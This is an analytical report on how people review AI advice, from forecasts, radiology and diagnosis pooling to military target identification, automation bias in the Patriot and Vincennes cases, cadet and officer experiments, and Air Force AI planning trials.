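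The same arithmetic applies to the bird and hotel-review tasks, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. With human review, accuracy on birds rose to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. Accuracy on hotel reviews fell to 69%, so people must have changed four more right answers to wrong ones per 100 than wrong answers to right ones.

An officer can also raise accuracy by overriding the machine less often. If he overrides it only on strong evidence, he might correct 4 errors and reverse 1 correct identification, which would bring accuracy to 93%.

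#### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but attacking a clinic is much worse than missing a command post. The next table compares four ways of handling the same 100 buildings. It counts a missed command post as one unit of harm and varies the number of units assigned to a wrongful attack.

| Policy | Wrongful attacks | Missed command posts | Accuracy | Cost if a wrongful attack counts as 1 | As 10 | As 30 |
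|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Override rarely | 6 | 1 | 93% | 7 | 61 | 181 |
| Override often | 4 | 9 | 87% | 13 | 49 | 129 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The officer who often overrides the software is the less accurate of the two reviewers, but the better one if a wrongful attack is more than four times as bad as a missed command post. If it is more than about 20 times as bad, it would be better not to act on the software's identifications at all, at least with reviewers like these. This calculation cannot determine whether an attack is lawful, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two errors against each other. But a commander who judges reviewers by accuracy alone is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

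Wrongly rejecting the machine's advice can also do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If software warns that a missile is approaching a ship, rejecting a correct warning may lose the ship, while accepting a false one may waste an interceptor. An officer who often overrides such warnings would then do even more harm than his accuracy suggests.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human reviewer may be worth including to prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Someone still has to check that the reviewer prevents them, because a reviewer who corrects only minor, obvious mistakes could improve the accuracy figures and leave the worst errors in place.

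### Can people learn when to override?

The experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten had conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each case.

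The combination did slightly better than the better of the human and the AI alone with that feedback (0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and a loss of 0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11), probably because people can judge explanations better once they have seen which ones accompany wrong answers.

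No study randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. If the effect is real, it would help the border analyst, who learns how her questions turned out, more than the targeting officer, who often gets no such feedback. Software that explains its recommendations to him could therefore increase his trust without making him better at spotting its errors.

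### Manual changes to supply forecasts

Companies have been reviewing machine forecasts for decades, and they can compare those forecasts with actual sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced the forecasts, and staff changed 75% of them on average. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

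At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones made little difference or made them worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage, so people do it only when they have reliable information, such as news of a coming promotion that the software has no data on. People often made small changes to show that they had looked at the forecast.

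Reductions helped much more than increases. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, probably because staff were too optimistic about sales. If the three companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points. The staff evidently had useful knowledge, but they intervened so often that they lost most of its benefit.

The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The software was estimating likely sales, but the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. A military supply officer who adds a safety margin to an ammunition forecast could look incompetent for the same reason. Reviewers can be scored fairly only if they and the machine are estimating the same quantity.

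Later evidence is no more favourable to reviewers. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that manual changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products.

The outcomes of most military supply forecasts are known quickly, so a logistics staff could run the same analysis on its own records. It would need to keep the software's original figure, the changed figure and the reason for the change. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

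### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how experts misuse advice. They hired 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the team used the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

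The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. An ideal reasoner should never do worse on average with more information, so the team looked for mistakes that would produce this pattern and found that a combination of two fitted best.

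One error was that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. This alone could not have made their judgments less accurate, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the truth.

The other was double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI says 30%. The AI's figure is above the 10% base rate, so she may take it as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate. But that figure may be based on the same shadow, and because it is lower than hers, it could be a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates,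 where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

An officer can make the same mistake with a satellite image. If he thinks a building looks like a command post and the software gives a moderate probability based on the same image, he may feel that a second source has confirmed his view.

Hospital records suggest that experts also override selectively. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines 117,063 lung scans from a large hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it marked clear, but on only 84% of those in which it detected a clot. In the first year they rejected 30% of its detected clots. These figures do not show who was right, so we cannot tell from them whether the overrides helped patients.

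### Giving each case to a person or the machine

If experts are bad at combining a machine's advice with their own judgement, an organisation can stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, depending on the probability the AI gave. The AI alone did best when it was confident that a condition was absent, while radiologists did better when the AI was unsure.

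The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed finding. For one lung condition, the AI should handle almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, given that a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This split would reduce costly mistakes and save about half of the radiologists' time. If radiologists could combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI advice, so better training might change the best split.

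Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). Their case is reasonable, but the calculation comes from experimental data, and the team did not test the separation in a hospital.

A more flexible approach, usually called learning to defer, trains a model to select which cases to pass to a person. In an image-classification experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model learned both to label images and to predict how a person would label them. It labelled the images on which its estimated reliability was higher than the person's and passed on the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

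The gain can be much smaller. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applies a learned rule to some of the same radiology data, with 159 radiologists and 324 X-rays. Even when human time was free, the rule beat the best single arrangement by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. As human time became more expensive, the rule assigned every case to the AI.

Defence would struggle to train such a rule for targets. Training requires many cases in which the truth, the machine's answer and the person's answer are all known. A logistics staff could collect these within months, and perhaps so could an air-surveillance unit that later identifies most of the aircraft it tracks. A targeting cell would have trouble establishing the truth about even a few dozen buildings.

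### Pooling diagnoses

Medicine also provides the best evidence that people and machines can do better together when neither has to take the other's advice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The physicians never saw the models' answers.

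A formula then merged the lists. It gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then multiplied the points by a weight that reflected the source's past accuracy. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with equal weight lists a blood clot first. The clot gets 1.5 points and pneumonia gets 1, so the clot leads the combined list.

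One physician plus one model did better than either alone, and larger groups of physicians and models did best overall. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding physicians still helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in roughly a third of those cases, and a group of five physicians in more than half. When both were wrong, a model and a physician were less likely than two models to give the same wrong answer.

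The gain probably won't be the same size in a real clinic. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and the models are several generations old. Newer models presumably miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves less for physicians to add. But the experiment shows that less accurate people can improve a more accurate machine's diagnoses if a formula combines the two. In the experiments on advice, people who were less accurate than the machine usually made the result worse.

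Pooling can also work on some answers that aren't probabilities. It worked here because medicine has a standard dictionary of diagnoses, which let software recognise when two differently worded answers meant the same disease. A unit that identifies ships or vehicles from a fixed list of types could use the same formula. Two plans for crossing a river are much harder to merge, because software can't use a dictionary to tell whether they are the same plan.

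### Pool, advise or divide?

Pooling is the natural choice for the border forecast, because the agency can eventually learn from the outcomes how much weight the analyst and the model each deserve. If the analyst has a source in the militia that the model lacks, she can factor it into her own estimate. If a source is so good that a fixed weight would give it too little influence, the agency could also let her change the pooled figure. The supply studies suggest allowing only large changes and requiring her to record a reason.

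Dividing the work requires some way to predict whether the person or the machine will do better on a given case. For chest X-rays, the AI's confidence helped predict this. In forecasting, a useful predictor has been much harder to find. The SAGE team saw no clear pattern in which questions suited people, and language models' stated confidence did not predict when they would beat an existing forecast. Where a person must approve every attack, a headquarters cannot leave the software to decide the cases in which it is confident. Officers could still spend more time on the cases in which it is uncertain, but they would then give the least attention to the software's confident errors.

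The remaining option is advice, for decisions that a person must make and a formula cannot. It has the weakest record of the three when the machine performs better than the person, so the reviewer needs to contribute something the machine lacks. An officer with a fresh patrol report is more likely to catch a false identification than one who looks again at the image the software already analysed. But extra information is not enough by itself. The radiologists who had the clinical history and the AI's prediction still gained nothing, on average, from the prediction.

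For a yes-or-no identification, a headquarters can use the hybrid confirmation tree to avoid relying on one person to weigh the software's advice. If the first officer and the software disagree, a second officer decides. The tree cannot catch an error that the first officer and the software share, which is a serious weakness if both work from the same image.

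## Do military personnel trust machine recommendations too much or too little?

Most experiments on machine advice tested civilians on tasks such as sorting hotel reviews or reading the X-rays of past patients, where a mistake hurt nobody. There is much less evidence on military decisions. Four recent experiments, three of them with military participants, found less blind trust in machines than critics of military AI often expect. But no participants worked for long with a system that is usually right, which is when over-reliance seems most likely. The debate also relies heavily on two accidents, one cited as a case of too much trust and the other as a case of too little.

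### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

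The battery crew relied on a wrong classification, but they had very little to check it against. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the airspace around them. The classification rule was also too loose, because it covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat.

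The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with too little attention to false alarms, so much of the excess trust came from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if standing procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders and not an operator's bias. A second Patriot accident that year brought the deaths to three. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

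The USS Vincennes is usually the opposite example, but the official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew overrode the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. Aegis apparently made no such identification. In an endorsement attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this still required human judgement.

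The crew misread the data. Aegis's sensors worked accurately and the airliner was climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others also believed it was descending, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The captain decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent.

The crew also believed a signal they should have doubted. The ship's IFF equipment picked up a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and an operator announced the contact as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left the equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

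Within a few minutes, the same crew disregarded accurate data and accepted a misleading signal. The chairman doubted that either mistake decided the outcome. The aircraft had taken off from a joint military and civilian airfield during the ship's gun battle with Iranian boats, it was heading for the ship, and it did not answer warnings. He was also defending the captain's conduct, so his view is not disinterested. He still recommended considering a display that would show whether a contact was climbing or descending, which would help a crew however much it trusted the system. After the accident, which killed 290 people, the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

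Accidents are poor evidence of how often crews trust machines too much or too little, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew rightly believed a machine or rightly overruled it. Experiments can count these correct decisions as well as the mistakes.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave their own answer first, then usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer.

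The survey randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was correct.

Willingness to switch answers after AI advice rose and then fell with a person's background in AI, which the survey measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at its peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, that a little knowledge makes them overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge corrects this. The estimate for people with the most background is based on few participants, since only 25 of some 9,000 answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

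A high rate of switching does not by itself show too much trust. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so anyone who believed the AI was well tested had good reason to follow it. The AI was right only about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing that.

Whether switching made answers more accurate is a better guide to judgement. Among people who did badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the switches that changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About 50% of these were corrections among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Switching also varied with skill at the task. People with perfect practice scores followed a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and a less-tested one 16% of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of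 the time however the survey described the AI.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
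| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from a less-tested adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The first three measures of reliance cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The 3.9% and 9.0% understate the risk because about half of those rounds had correct advice, which made this error impossible. The adjusted rates, which account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, are a better guide. Their 95% intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

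The 44.4% figure probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. If a cadet had already answered correctly and the software then gave the same answer, they seem to have counted the cadet as rejecting correct advice.

The totals support this reading. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should have included it, and the analysis covers 516. About 258 of those would have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 as rejections. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so they are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer in nearly 90% of these, and most of the "rejections" were probably agreements. Kahn and colleagues also caution that a participant may keep her first answer because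 she is confident in it, not because she distrusts the AI. The study therefore shows that cadets followed less bad advice than the public did, but it cannot show that they rejected too much good advice.

Cadets paid attention to the adviser's stated testing, while young members of the public did not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. The study also reports overall switching rates about twice as high as those in the table and does not explain the discrepancy, so the contrast between the two conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but it could not improve the cadets' answers here because the description of the testing was unrelated to the adviser's actual accuracy. In the field, it helps only if the tests resembled the unit's combat conditions. The Patriot crew, for example, had a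 fully developed system, but its classification rule did not suit Iraq.

#### Did training make the difference?

The study reported in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) did not test the effect of training, despite the article's title. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and the cadets scored almost twice as high on AI knowledge as the public. They were also more enthusiastic about AI and more worried about its dangers. But once the analysis separated cadets from the public, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

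The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They were all at an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They were also better at the task, and the adjustment for skill is rough because it relies on only five practice rounds. Most were men, and all had volunteered for the survey for a small amount of course credit.

The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the aircraft task is the same and the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. The first reason is fair, but the second is doubtful because ChatGPT came out in the meantime and gave many people first-hand experience of AI answers that sound confident but are wrong. A group of young civilians tested in 2025 might have followed bad advice less often too.

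An academy could settle the question by randomly assigning cadets to a course on AI advice and testing them afterwards, as the SAGE team did with its half-hour forecasting course. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The Patriot case shows that an army can also train people to trust a system too much.

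The aircraft test could not measure errors of omission. It also had participants record an independent judgement first. A targeting officer who sees a building only after software has flagged it has made no such judgement, so he may be easier to mislead than the cadets were.

### A replica of a targeting system

The experiments closest to real targeting come from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of a decision-support system in use for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants considered proposed strikes based on information from either the software or human intelligence officers.

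*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky contrasts this with legal and ethical writing that often assumes, without evidence, that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. He notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

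The study is good evidence that a recommendation's source affects how officers respond to it. It is much weaker evidence that they trust machines too little, because an approval rate measures willingness to strike, not accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed strikes are against real command posts and 20 are based on false identifications. Officers approve 80 strikes when the information comes from colleagues and 70 when it comes from software. With the same 70% approval rate, suspicion of the software could have prevented ten wrongful attacks, if the ten extra refusals were all false identifications, or caused the unit to miss ten real command posts.

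Whether officers should approve fewer machine-sourced strikes depends on how accurate the software and the intelligence officers are. If the software misidentifies more buildings, the participants' caution was justified and is not algorithm aversion. The comparison also does not rule out automation bias. An officer who approves 95% of his colleagues' targets and 90% of the software's trusts the software less but may still trust both far too much.

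The effect of extra information is equally hard to judge. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But detail can make a false identification more convincing. In the civilian experiments, explanations tended to accompany worse results when people never learned the right answers, and targeting officers often never learn them. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, offers some support for explanations. Experienced professionals in that study were more accurate with recommendations that were easier to explain, although self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

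The reviewer's own attitudes may matter as much as the interface. According to a reader's summary of the Israeli study, posted under Schneier's article, approval was higher among men, conservatives and people with a stronger desire for revenge. If that is right, two officers looking at the same screen could reach different decisions for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Shoot or hold fire?

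An Australian experiment, unlike the Israeli one, had a right answer for every case. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a gun or a harmless object (a camera or phone). Participants clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

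Some clips had no labels. Others were labelled, correctly or incorrectly, with boxes and captions like those that object-recognition software produces. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed how often participants made the right decision.

Accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. If the published estimates are read as a standard logistic model, participants in one set of higher-resolution clips decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, meaning that they usually shot an unarmed person. A correct label could have improved those decisions considerably. In the other set of clips, participants were right about 95% of the time, so no label could have helped much.

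Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own observations to information from a machine, but the camera results suggest that confidence in those observations can be badly misplaced. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. Doing so was reasonable, since half the labels were incorrect.

With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect. The most precise estimate of the effect of correct labels is zero, but its 95% interval runs from a one-third decrease in the odds of a right decision to a 50% increase, and either would matter to a commander.

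### Working with a system that is usually right

In the aircraft tests and the Australian one, the machine was wrong about as often as it was right. No army would knowingly field such a system, and people probably treat a more accurate one differently, because an officer who has checked 200 correct identifications in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

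The number of targets also matters. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, where a traditional process might identify 100 in a year. If the system is right 98% of the time, one target a day is wrong on average, and an officer who reviews all 50 in an eight-hour shift has less than ten minutes for each. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. It put them under time pressure by giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, but a few quick decisions are weak evidence of how an officer would review targets in the last hour of a long shift. This may be why the Israeli results seem to conflict with Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which reported little human oversight of AI targeting in Gaza.

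The cadets also had no commander waiting for an answer when they rejected the software's advice about a picture of an aircraft. A junior officer who rejects a target may have to explain the delay to someone who wants it hit. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested the aircraft was a commercial flight did not persuade the rest of the team. Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments with teams, non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may behave differently from students in their early twenties.

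Longer experience could also reduce trust. Earlier research cited by Dobos and colleagues found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, so one notorious wrong strike might lead a unit to reject good recommendations for months. Because these experiments were short, they are better evidence about how people treat an unfamiliar machine than about how they treat one they use every day. Their short length does not prove that officers in the field trust machines too much.

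A more realistic experiment is hard to run because the machine would rarely be wrong, leaving few errors to study. If the advice had been wrong in 1% of rounds, 236 cadets doing ten rounds each would have seen about 24 wrong recommendations in total. Researchers avoid this problem by making the machine wrong far more often, but people have good reason to distrust such a machine. A headquarters should therefore not treat the cadets' 8% as an estimate of how often its own officers would accept a false target.

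## Do planning staffs do better with machine-generated options?

An officer reviewing a target identification accepts or rejects one claim, while a planning staff has to choose between several plans, and usually nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have turned out. Software can now produce plans in seconds. In US Air Force experiments it was much faster than people, and the best tool also produced far fewer unworkable plans. The published results do not show whether commanders who used it would make better decisions.

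### From an order to a decision

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes how planning starts under US joint doctrine. In a step called mission analysis, the staff reads its orders, the intelligence and the list of available forces. It works out what it must do, what it may not do, which facts it can rely on, what it has to assume and what the commander still needs to know. The staff draws up several possible plans, known as courses of action, only after this step.

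Each plan should pass four tests. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable (meaning that it would achieve the mission), and clearly different from the other plans. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, wrote these tests into the instructions for their planning software. Officers then play the plans through against the enemy's likely moves, compare them and recommend one to the commander.

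A brigade that has to cross a river with two bridges could use software to generate crossing plans, check that the tanks can arrive on time, simulate the fighting or rank the results. A program that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a language-model tool, Donovan, that gave movement times without calculating them. An ordinary route calculator would be safer for that step.

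### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In April 2025 the Air Force held its first Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At these two-week events in Las Vegas, programmers from companies and the military build tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try the tools in a simulated battle. The problems are tactical and take minutes or an hour, such as finding a new base for aircraft whose airfield is damaged. The table combines the Air Force's releases with figures that officers gave reporters.

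| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people with software | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | No figures | Team decision time cut seven-fold; three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Machine errors similar to human errors; one tool about 70% valid |
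| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figures | No figures | No figures |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that the battle managers in DASH 1 first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. A second group that repeated the exercise without the software would have shown how much.

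The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. It describes the software as about as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day.

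Even the speed gain is uncertain. Claude's figures imply that the software is 120 times faster per batch of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, but he and Claude may have been timing different things.

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, with three minutes to deal with each problem. If 70% were valid, as with one company's tool, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, so in practice she has to rely on the software to choose which ones she sees. Hill and Gerras (2024) predict that people under this kind of pressure will approve recommendations in bundles or defer to the machine. They did not test this prediction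 experimentally, but the arithmetic supports it.

#### How good was the 97%?

The most striking result comes from DASH 3, which involved American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human ones. This compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and its release omits who the judges were, how many plans they scored, whether they knew which came from software, and how the other tools did.

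Ohlund listed several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces, using about 20 pages of new material. The winning company had converted every spreadsheet and document into a form its software could read, and the "under a minute" figure presumably excludes that work. The test has some relevance to real wars, which also bring unfamiliar problems and stress, but it is weak evidence of how the tools would compare with an experienced staff on its usual work.

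The 48% also understates a crew's chance of having a workable plan when it draws up several. If it draws up three and each independently has a 48% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one works is 86%, although the crew will have difficulty knowing which one.

More importantly, the 97% measures only the software. To find out whether the tool helped crews, the Air Force would have to score the plans they finally chose with and without it, and it published no such comparison for DASH 3. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, but crews could spend the time they saved repairing a poor plan. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's own model. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) observes that most studies concentrate on the technology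 and neglect the staff's step-by-step procedure.

#### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that each tool's output fed the next. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that operators also served as evaluators and gave feedback to developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve software, but the resulting scores are unlikely to be impartial. Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the chain is right only 73% of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that analysis of the data was still under way.

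The July experiment again involved recommending actions and building courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command). The article gives no measure of speed or quality, but it quotes Ohlund as saying that the work had turned to game theory and to problems with no perfect answer.

### What do language models get wrong in planning?

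*MA-Bench* tests mission analysis, the step before any plan exists. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a list of 1,257 requirements for what a good analysis should contain or avoid. Twenty language models, including several released in 2026, wrote briefs, and another model graded them. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

Across 16 of the models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that were stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that had to be pieced together and 33% of those that had to be inferred. In one scenario, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while secretly preparing for possible regime change, and a good brief points out that the preparations could discredit the protection mission. The models were particularly weak at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31%) and which decisions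 lay ahead (38%).

At least six in ten of the missed points were omissions. These are hard for a reviewer to catch, because every sentence in the brief may be true. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief said only "willing regional partners". The phrase reads well but is too vague to plan from. A reviewer therefore needs her own list of what the brief should contain.

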